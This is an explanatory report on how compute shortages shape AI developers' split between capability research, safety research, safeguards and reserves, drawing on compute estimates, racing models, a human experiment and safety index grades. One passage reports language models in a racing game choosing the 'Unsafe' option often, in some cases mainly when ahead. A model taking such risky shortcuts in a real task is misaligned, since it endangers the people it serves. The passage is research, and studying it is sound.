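# How compute scarcity shapes AI developers' choices between near-term progress and resilience

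## What do AI developers use computing power for, and why is it scarce?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind need large amounts of computing power, or "compute", to build and run their models. Each company must divide a limited supply among serving customers, building stronger models, making models safer, monitoring what models do, and keeping some in reserve for emergencies. In 2026 the leading companies have wanted more compute than they could get. This report examines how such a shortage changes that division, and whether it pushes developers toward work that brings results soon and away from work that prevents or limits failures.

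Even if compute is scarce and a developer uses little of it for safety and backup, scarcity may not be the reason. Showing that scarcity is the cause would require separate evidence.

### Where the compute goes

Compute comes from specialized chips in data centers, and the simplest way to count its use is in chip-hours. To compare fleets, analysts convert different chips into an equivalent number of one reference chip, usually Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, does this in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. This is a rough measure that leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can produce a model's answers.

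Running a trained model is called inference, and most of it serves customers. Lennart Heim, an AI hardware researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, says that if ten times as many people each use a model ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute. Demand for inference peaks when people are awake, while training runs around the clock.

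Capability research covers training stronger models and running the experiments that lead up to that training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more compute for experiments than for final training runs in 2024. Safety research, meaning work to make models less likely to cause harm, also involves training and testing models. For example, a team might deliberately train a model to misbehave and then test whether they can detect the misbehavior. Safety research overlaps with capability research, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

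Safeguards are systems that check, limit or stop what a model does. Examples include classifiers that screen requests and replies, and a second model that monitors an agent at work. Safeguards use more compute as they check more traffic. Finally, some capacity sits idle, either because demand is low at that hour or because the company is holding it for peaks and breakdowns.

Public figures give only a coarse breakdown of compute use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, a smaller share than the year before, and the other half for inference. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference compute, so about 60% of its compute spending went to research. Neither breakdown separates safety research from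 capability research, the distinction that matters most here.

### Resilience, and when it pays

Resilience is the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from failures. Its four parts are safety research, safeguards, security and redundancy. Their benefits arrive on quite different schedules, although people often describe all four as long-term investments.

A product launch can bring in money within days, and a training run starts to earn money when the model is released. Safety research may help only when a later, more capable model would otherwise have caused harm, and nobody sees the harm it prevented. Some of it helps sooner, because it also prevents failures that customers dislike, such as agents deleting their files. Safeguards can prevent misuse from the first day of release, but they use compute every day. Security keeps intruders away from a company's systems and the model itself.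 It helps when somebody tries to break in, and it requires more staff time than chips.

Redundancy means spare capacity, backups and alternative suppliers. Its benefits are invisible until a data center fails or a supplier backs out, and then customers notice within minutes whether the company had it. A short-sighted developer could therefore keep decent backups while underfunding its safety research, so low spending on one part of resilience is weak evidence of low spending on the others.

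### Price, physical limits and budgets

Compute is scarce when a developer wants more than it can get at the going price, or must give up something valuable to get it. Scarcity can have different causes, which affect safety work differently.

Sometimes compute is available but expensive. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Normally the rent on a given chip falls as better ones appear. When price is the only obstacle, a developer can still run any safety project it is willing to pay for.

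A physical limit is harder to overcome with money. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, for more manufacturing capacity and were refused. Long contracts commit so much output that extra capacity is sometimes unavailable at any price. The limit may also be memory, packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one unit), electric power, or sites with a grid connection.

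Signed contracts don't remove such a limit. *IPO前的军备竞赛* (龙) cites a count by the news site The Information, which found that Anthropic signed contracts for at least 14.8 gigawatts of capacity in eleven months. That is roughly ten times what Anthropic was thought to have at the end of 2025. The capacity is due to arrive over several years, and problems with permits, grid connections or missing parts could delay it.

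A developer with enough money can still rent chips from another company, but this doesn't increase the world's supply. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of another, from its rival xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

Finally, compute can be scarce because a developer can't afford the chips that are for sale. Academic researchers are in this position. The leading companies mostly aren't, if Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) is right. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and investors lent nearly all of the $50 billion. Google and Broadcom, which profit from the chips, guaranteed most of the lending, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest.

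Money could become scarcer than chips for Anthropic. Its compute costs reached 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), which draws on the same securities filing, reports that the company has also committed to more than $895 billion of future spending, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on how heavily customers use its models from month to month. If usage dropped, the company might have plenty of chips but too little money, and safety teams would then be competing for salaries as well as compute.

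### A company with 100 units that wants 130

The opportunity cost of using compute is the value of the best use given up, which can be far above the price. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, but its teams want 130: 60 to serve customers, 45 for capability research, 10 for safety research, 5 for safeguards and 10 to hold in reserve. A unit rents for $1 million a year, and managers think each of the 130 is worth at least that. If 30 more units were available at that price, the company would rent them and every team would get what it wanted.

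No more units are available to rent, so managers rank the uses for all 130 units by value and run the best 100. This raises the cutoff from $1 million to, say, $2 million, which is now the opportunity cost of a unit even though the rent hasn't changed. A safety project worth $1.5 million to the company would have gone ahead before but now doesn't, although no one has changed their mind about safety.

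But a customer service worth $1.5 million is cut too. Scarcity alone doesn't determine whether the safety share (safety research as a fraction of all compute) rises or falls, because that depends on how many safety units fall between the old cutoff and the new one. With 130 units, the share would have been 10 in 130, or 7.7%. If six of the ten safety units are worth less than $2 million, four remain and the share drops to 4%. If only one is, nine remain and the share rises to 9%.

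In this example, cutting safety research, safeguards and the reserve entirely would free only 25 units, so the company would also have to cut computing power for customers or capability research. The example also ranks uses by their value to the company, so harm to outsiders counts only as far as the law, the company's reputation or its managers' consciences make it matter to the company.

### Why fast growth doesn't end the shortage

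*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Computing power is still scarce because demand has apparently grown faster.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compared the growth of supply and demand for inference. Capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, was growing about tenfold. If supply and demand started equal and kept growing at those rates, demand at current prices would be about three times supply after one year and almost nine times after two.

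The starting point is very uncertain, though. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone could supply 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, against demand of 200 million to 4 billion. Much depends on how much text a model has to process at once, so the shortage probably came first for long agent tasks and later, if at all, for short questions. Li's newer measure in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* is somewhat more hopeful. It shows capacity for agent work growing 4.6-fold in a year, which is still well short of tenfold.

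Revenue growth also points to rising demand. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026).

Supply can't grow that fast because a new chip plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Chip output in 2026 depends on what manufacturers invested in 2023 and 2024, and CNAS finds that TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in those years than in 2022. They had reason to be cautious. Repeated booms and busts have reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones, and TSMC's chief executive has said he is nervous about whether AI demand is real.

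Pricing also prolongs the shortage. A high enough price would reduce demand to match supply, but Heim observes that AI companies have so far preferred to limit usage rather than raise prices. Customers on flat subscriptions still want more usage than the companies can provide.

### Who has how much

Epoch AI's latest estimates of each developer's computing power are for the end of 2025. They include rented chips but exclude chips that a parent company uses for other business, such as ranking advertisements.

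| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap too much to rank the two with confidence. OpenAI's estimate is the best supported because the company disclosed its electrical capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Accounting for better chips, its computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years.

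The five median estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's supply, and OpenAI and Anthropic together 15–20%. The supply that the five didn't use went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and other uses. Leading developers can therefore still grow faster than the world's supply by outbidding other users, but only for a while. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, and they hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

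Spending has climbed steeply too. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July through September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year, and its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

### Supply in late 2026

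The scarcest input keeps changing. CNAS names electric power as the most common limit on new AI data centers in 2024 and 2025, and chips in 2026. The limit within chip production has also changed. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, the parts that do the calculating. Chip designers could take logic capacity from smartphones, but AI chips already used almost all the packaging and memory.

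By spring 2026 the shortage of chip packaging was easing, but logic chips had become in short supply. TSMC was running its most sought-after production lines near or above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. Memory was also in short supply. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it for AI leaves less memory for phones and computers.

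News reports from autumn 2026 point mostly to memory as the main shortage. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last through mid-2027 and sees little chance of supply meeting demand before late 2028. His forecast should be treated with some caution, because he sells memory and buyers who expect a long shortage order early. But prices so far are consistent with it. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) attributes the soaring price of graphics processors to the memory shortage. Memory is probably the main constraint in late 2026, with advanced logic close behind, though a particular developer may be limited instead by a late building or a missing grid connection.

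Large amounts of new compute are arriving despite the scarcity. Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That quarter's shipments exceeded OpenAI's entire estimated fleet at the end of 2025. A glut could even follow. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises that risk for memory.

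### Would more chips mean more safety?

Suppose a developer gives 3% of its compute to safety research in a year when it can't get enough chips. Scarcity may be the reason. Or the developer's managers may care more about the next model, and would still choose 3% if they had twice as many chips. The safety team may have few experiments that more compute would improve. Or the developer may have too few safety researchers to use more compute, and would need to hire before extra chips could help.

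These explanations lead to different expectations. If scarcity is the cause, safety researchers should have good experiments waiting for compute, and their share should recover when a big new data center opens. If safety research is a low priority, experiments should also be waiting, but the new chips will go to other teams. If there are too few safety researchers or projects, few experiments should be waiting. At OpenAI, a team that kept a constant share of the company's compute from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 would have ended up with about 17 times as much. If a safety team there had less than it could use, the company's total supply of chips can't be the whole explanation, and it would help to know how much compute other teams received over the same two years.

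## Do developers that are behind their rivals cut safety?

A developer that trails its rivals may be tempted to catch up by moving compute from safety work to capability research, however many chips it has. Falling behind and running short of compute often go together, because a developer with few chips usually progresses slowly, but they are separate possible causes of weak safety work.

### A private prize and a shared disaster

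Suppose three companies are racing to build a very powerful AI system. Each expects to be worth $150 billion, which includes a one-in-three chance of winning a market worth $100 billion. If one company moved some compute from safety research to capability research, its chance of winning would rise by 5 percentage points, an expected gain of $5 billion. The chance of a disaster that ruins all three companies would also rise by 2 percentage points, an expected loss of $3 billion for that company.

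The company comes out $2 billion ahead, so it makes the move. But its rivals face the same choice. If all three make the move, each is back to a one-in-three chance of winning, the chance of disaster has risen by 6 points, and each company is $9 billion worse off. The companies don't count the harm to everyone else.

This happens because each company counts only its own loss from a disaster that would hit all of them, and because each can improve its odds of winning only by worsening its rivals' odds. Neither cause requires compute to be scarce, so companies with twice as many chips could face the same temptation.

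### More rivals, or more compute for each

Whether extra compute makes a race safer may depend on how many companies are in it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI.

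If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

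The same critical number determines what extra resources do. They always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they also lower the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, because each firm can afford more safety along with more speed. With many firms, they raise it. A compute shortage would therefore make a small group of developers less safe and a large group safer.

Nobody knows the critical number for the real industry. People could use the model to argue for giving developers more compute for the sake of safety, or for restricting it.

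### When two rivals can both hold back

A shared danger can also make rivals more careful. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge improves at a constant speed *g*, below that maximum. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could occur that would end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

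If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, they avoid the danger, and each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the danger from racing is smaller than this loss, they race, because slowing down isn't worth it even if both do it. If only one firm slows down, it loses more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps advancing. When the danger exceeds this larger loss, a leading firm prefers to slow down at least briefly even if its rival never does, so constant racing by both can't last.

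With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a danger of 0.9, in which a small leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will keep racing after that, slowing down earns the leader 0.340 and racing earns it 0.345, so the leader keeps racing.

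In the model's cooperative outcome, the firm that is behind still races until it catches up. This adds no danger in the model because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. Real developers that are behind can also do harm, for instance by releasing an AI system with weak safeguards.

The model doesn't include a compute budget, so it can't show directly what scarcity does. It does suggest that scarcity could weaken restraint indirectly, because firms that care less about future profits are less able to sustain restraint, and a developer running out of money might well care less about them. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If firms use new AI models internally for months before releasing them, a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

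### How strong is each incentive?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the racing comes from the prize and how much from the shared danger. It models three identical companies from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much compute to put into capability research. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which makes every later AI model less dangerous.

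A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated danger by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. *N* is the number of companies, and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future. The prize makes up a share π of the industry's value, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the prize. With Gan's numbers, the required reduction is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a rule that binds all three companies, it is only *r*, or 0.25%.

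| Situation | Required reduction in danger per month of delay | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins, but each counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
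| One rule binds all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the danger the prize explains depends on what Gan changes first. Removing the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which makes the prize look like the main cause. If Gan instead starts by making each company count the full danger, the chance falls to 33%, which leaves much less for the prize to explain. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the prize's average share is 44%.

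These figures are assumptions in a scenario, not measurements of the real industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set κ so that racing companies would choose to use half their compute for capability research. The prize's large role follows partly from that value of κ.

In Gan's model, safety research gets a fixed 5% of all compute, so no company cuts it. But the model does show how racing can offset some of the benefit of extra safety work. If every company must instead spend 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It doesn't fall further because the companies also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which leaves none for customers. With the same 25% for safety and a common rule on capability research, the chance is 4%.

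The models differ on what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when a company convincingly commits to more safety. In Gan's model, whether rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize, and with the baseline numbers they don't. They respond only partly to a larger slowdown.

### An experiment on racing

Gan's companies are identical, so none is ever behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when one player can pull ahead. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person.

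In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Safe also paid less. If the rival chose Safe, a player earned 1 unit of money for Safe and 2.4 for Unsafe, and if the rival chose Unsafe, the player earned 0.6 for Safe and 2 for Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

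Choosing Unsafe put only the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that chance.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the riskier groups, then, players do much better if both stay safe. But if one player stays safe throughout, the other can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once. Even in the 90% group, that single choice carries only a 10% risk, and the player who makes it can expect about 99 units.

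From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the others. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, but it didn't. They also predicted that people's general willingness to gamble would matter, but it made no significant difference. They added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

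The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals' choices. In the simpler analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a fuller analysis, this ratio was about 1.8 for players who had just chosen Safe themselves.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed,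 so another experiment should test the patterns before anyone relies on them.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with language models and found that different models behaved differently. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it led and 33% when it was last. When the prompt gave it a risk-loving personality, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when it led and 50% when it was last. It is also unclear how well models follow the game, because Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers checked, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. These results are therefore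 poor evidence about how people or companies behave.

### What a game for a few pounds can show about companies

Players received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. The experiment shows that people will take risks to win a race even when nobody's job or company depends on it, and that they respond when a rival takes risks. It can't show how strongly a company would react. A company with billions of dollars at stake has a stronger temptation to race, but it also has stronger reasons for caution and must answer to lawyers, regulators and customers.

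The game also left out the possibility of a shared disaster. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who chose Unsafe put nobody else's earnings at risk.

The game also did not include scarcity, since every player had enough resources to choose Safe in every round. A test of scarcity would give some players fewer resources than others, keep all players level in the race, and compare their choices.

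### Do developers with more compute have better safety records?

A company may close a safety team because of an internal dispute or a reorganization, so a few closures are weak evidence that developers are cutting safety to compete. Writers on the AI race often cite them nonetheless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, treats them as evidence that American and Chinese developers are keeping safety costs low to gain speed.

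The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a broader comparison. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table shows the developers' scores beside Epoch AI's compute estimates, which exist for five of the nine. The table's earlier grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

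| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 (top grade = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | no estimate | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | no estimate | D- | D- | 0.87 |
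| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | no estimate | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | no estimate | no grade | F | 0.33 |

Among the five developers with compute estimates, those with more compute tend to score higher. With only five companies, this could easily be luck, because a random ordering would match at least as well about 12% of the time.

The exceptions matter more. Anthropic has the best score, though it has less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Meta has over 80% as much compute as Anthropic but only half its score.

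SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) is the strongest case against the scarcity explanation. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and gave the company a failing grade. Yet it agreed to rent Anthropic a data center with roughly half as much compute as SpaceXAI was using in total at the end of 2025. A developer with that much compute to rent out could surely have spared some for safety research, if it had employed people to do it. Anthropic received the best grade even though it was so short of compute that it rented from a rival.

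These grades are a rough guide to safety effort. Many of the 37 indicators reward openness, and ten concern information sharing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and they hold the top five places. Developers that answer surveys may take safety more seriously, or reviewers may have had more evidence to credit. The index also doesn't measure how much compute goes to safety, which few developers disclose.

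### Chinese developers under export controls

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These export controls create a shortage that Chinese developers didn't choose, so China is a natural place to study the effects of scarcity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much total AI compute as China. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a comparable Chinese one.

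The three Chinese developers in the index average 0.74, and the five American ones 1.78. A lack of chips might explain the gap, but if it did, Chinese developers should do worst at safety work that needs a lot of compute, and about as well as others at work that needs little.

The grades don't follow that pattern. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no safety framework, a document that describes which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Writing one takes staff time but almost no compute. Reviewers also gave all three an F or D- for governance, which covers areas such as company structure and whistleblower protection.

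The Chinese developers did better in some areas that depend on how the models behave. On current harms, a category that includes safety benchmark results, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C-, compared with a D- for Meta and an F for SpaceXAI. Scarcity is most plausible as an explanation in risk assessment, where all three Chinese developers received an F, because testing a model for dangerous abilities uses compute that they may be less willing to spare. But the tests also require specialists, and developers must decide to publish the results, so the F could have other causes.

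Regulation may explain more of the Chinese pattern. Reviewers thought the ratings of Chinese developers largely reflected the country's rules, and they criticized the companies for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance. A Chinese developer might therefore do little beyond what the state requires, however many chips it had. Reviewers who rely on public documents may also miss some of the companies' safety work, especially as only Z.ai answered the survey.

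The comparison with Europe suggests the same. The French developer Mistral has the lowest score, even though it isn't subject to the American restrictions that Chinese companies face. It is much smaller than Google or Meta, so it may lack the money for enough compute. But reviewers found that its leaders play down the most serious risks and sometimes dismiss them, and having more chips wouldn't change that attitude.

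Export controls could also improve safety at American developers by giving them room to slow down. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't split their work perfectly among more chips. An American developer could therefore match a Chinese rival's speed with a fraction of its own compute and use much of the rest for safety and security. But Anthropic, for example, can't safely use its advantage over DeepSeek to slow down if it is mainly worried about another American developer, such as OpenAI.

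### Market position, regulation and leadership

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the industry and also have the three highest scores in the index, which fits the idea that trailing developers neglect safety. Changes over time fit it less well, because Meta and SpaceXAI both trail the leaders, but between December 2025 and July 2026 Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while SpaceXAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta published a more detailed safety framework during that period. SpaceXAI's fall may be partly due to two new indicators in the index, on safety incidents and military use.

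Developers that are ahead have also weakened their safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to serious danger. Some made their promises depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the institute's reviewers, says the race has become more extreme. These changes resemble the experiment's clearest result, which was that players responded to the risks a rival took. They suggest that racing puts pressure on the whole industry, including the developers that are ahead and have more compute than almost anyone else.

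Fortune (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blames weak regulation for the low grades. Governments can change what developers do. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the US government wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models over their hacking abilities. These interventions concerned very capable models, so government pressure may partly explain why leading developers take more safety steps.

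Regulation can't be the whole explanation either. Mistral scored lowest even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules. European compliance deadlines were still approaching when the reviewers collected their evidence, so a later index will be a fairer test of those rules. American developers' grades range from Anthropic's C+ to SpaceXAI's F, although they operate under much the same federal law.

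Leadership probably explains the gap between Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's safety records better than compute does, since SpaceXAI had chips to spare and the weaker record. But leaders' commitment to safety is hard to measure, because outsiders judge it largely by those same records. It also doesn't protect a company from competitive pressure, as Anthropic's weakened promise to pause shows.

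## How much computing power goes to safety, and have pledges been kept?

Outsiders could judge a company's commitment to safety more directly if they knew how much compute its safety research used. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate covering a single week. OpenAI made a promise about its compute in 2023, and people still disagree about what it promised and whether it has kept that promise.

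### One week at Anthropic

Between July 13 and July 20, 2026, safety research used about 6% of the compute that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development. The estimate is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*; the others cover how much of the research AI does itself and how well the company oversees its AI agents. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic included compute because it shows where a developer is putting its effort and is among the easiest research inputs to verify.

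Anthropic considers the 6% conservative, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company didn't count projects that made models both safer and more capable, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers. Safety research also usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so a safety team can do a lot of work with a small share of the chips.

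News reports disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of Anthropic's research compute that went to AI-driven research. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. On the second reading, safety's share was about twice as high in AI-driven research as in the company's research overall, which would be encouraging if AI takes over more of the work. The first reading seems somewhat more likely, because EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, and setting such a limit would require knowing how much compute AI-driven research uses.

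Neither reading conflicts with Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led about 26% of AI research work in August, because that estimate comes from a sample of about 15,000 tasks, which differ enormously in how much compute they need.

A week is a short time over which to measure safety's share of research compute, because the share changes as large training runs start and stop. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research, including 6 for safety and 40 for one large training run. When the run ends and its 40 units go to serving customers, safety's share rises from 6% to 10%, even though it still uses 6 units. Anthropic hopes to publish more data, which would show whether July was typical. It also plans to give outside evaluators enough access to check the figures.

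The 6% is a share of research compute only. Epoch AI estimated that about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research. If that split still held in July 2026, safety research used about 3.6% of the company's total compute. The figure may have been lower, because sales to customers grew fast in 2026.

A few percent of a very large fleet is still a lot of compute. Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 3.6% of that would be about 43,000. By comparison, OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023 was about 100,000, judging by Epoch AI's estimates of its later size and growth.

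Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic, which he runs, has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI. Those efforts include informing the public and arguing for regulation, so his description and the 6% can both be accurate. But readers who took him to mean a fifth or a quarter of the company's chips would greatly overestimate the share.

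### What the other leading developers have disclosed

Outsiders know less about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI has estimated OpenAI's total research compute and Google DeepMind's total compute, but neither estimate shows how much goes to safety.

Developers have become more secretive about their models. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now release several of their most resource-intensive systems without disclosing their size, training data or training time. Outsiders can still estimate how much compute went into training a model, but they have no similar way to estimate safety compute, because nobody outside a data center can tell whether a chip is running a safety experiment.

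It would be especially useful to know how the safety share has changed over time. If Anthropic's share fell from 10% before the shortage of 2026 to 6% during it, scarcity would be a plausible cause, but scarcity would look much less important if the share was 6% all along. Data from a single week in July can't distinguish these cases. It would also help to know how often each company refuses compute requests from safety teams compared with other teams.

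### One company, five safety shares

Even if every developer published the share of its compute that goes to safety, the numbers might not be comparable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes standard categories and illustrates them with an invented company. The company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for research with little effect on capability, and 4% for safeguard classifiers. Another 7% sits idle, and most of the rest serves customers.

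The table shows the safety share this company could report under different definitions. The last row assumes that 10 of the 64 points of capability research also make models safer, which Dean and Larsen don't assume in their example.

| What the company counts as safety | What it compares this with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research with little effect on capability | All compute | 4% |
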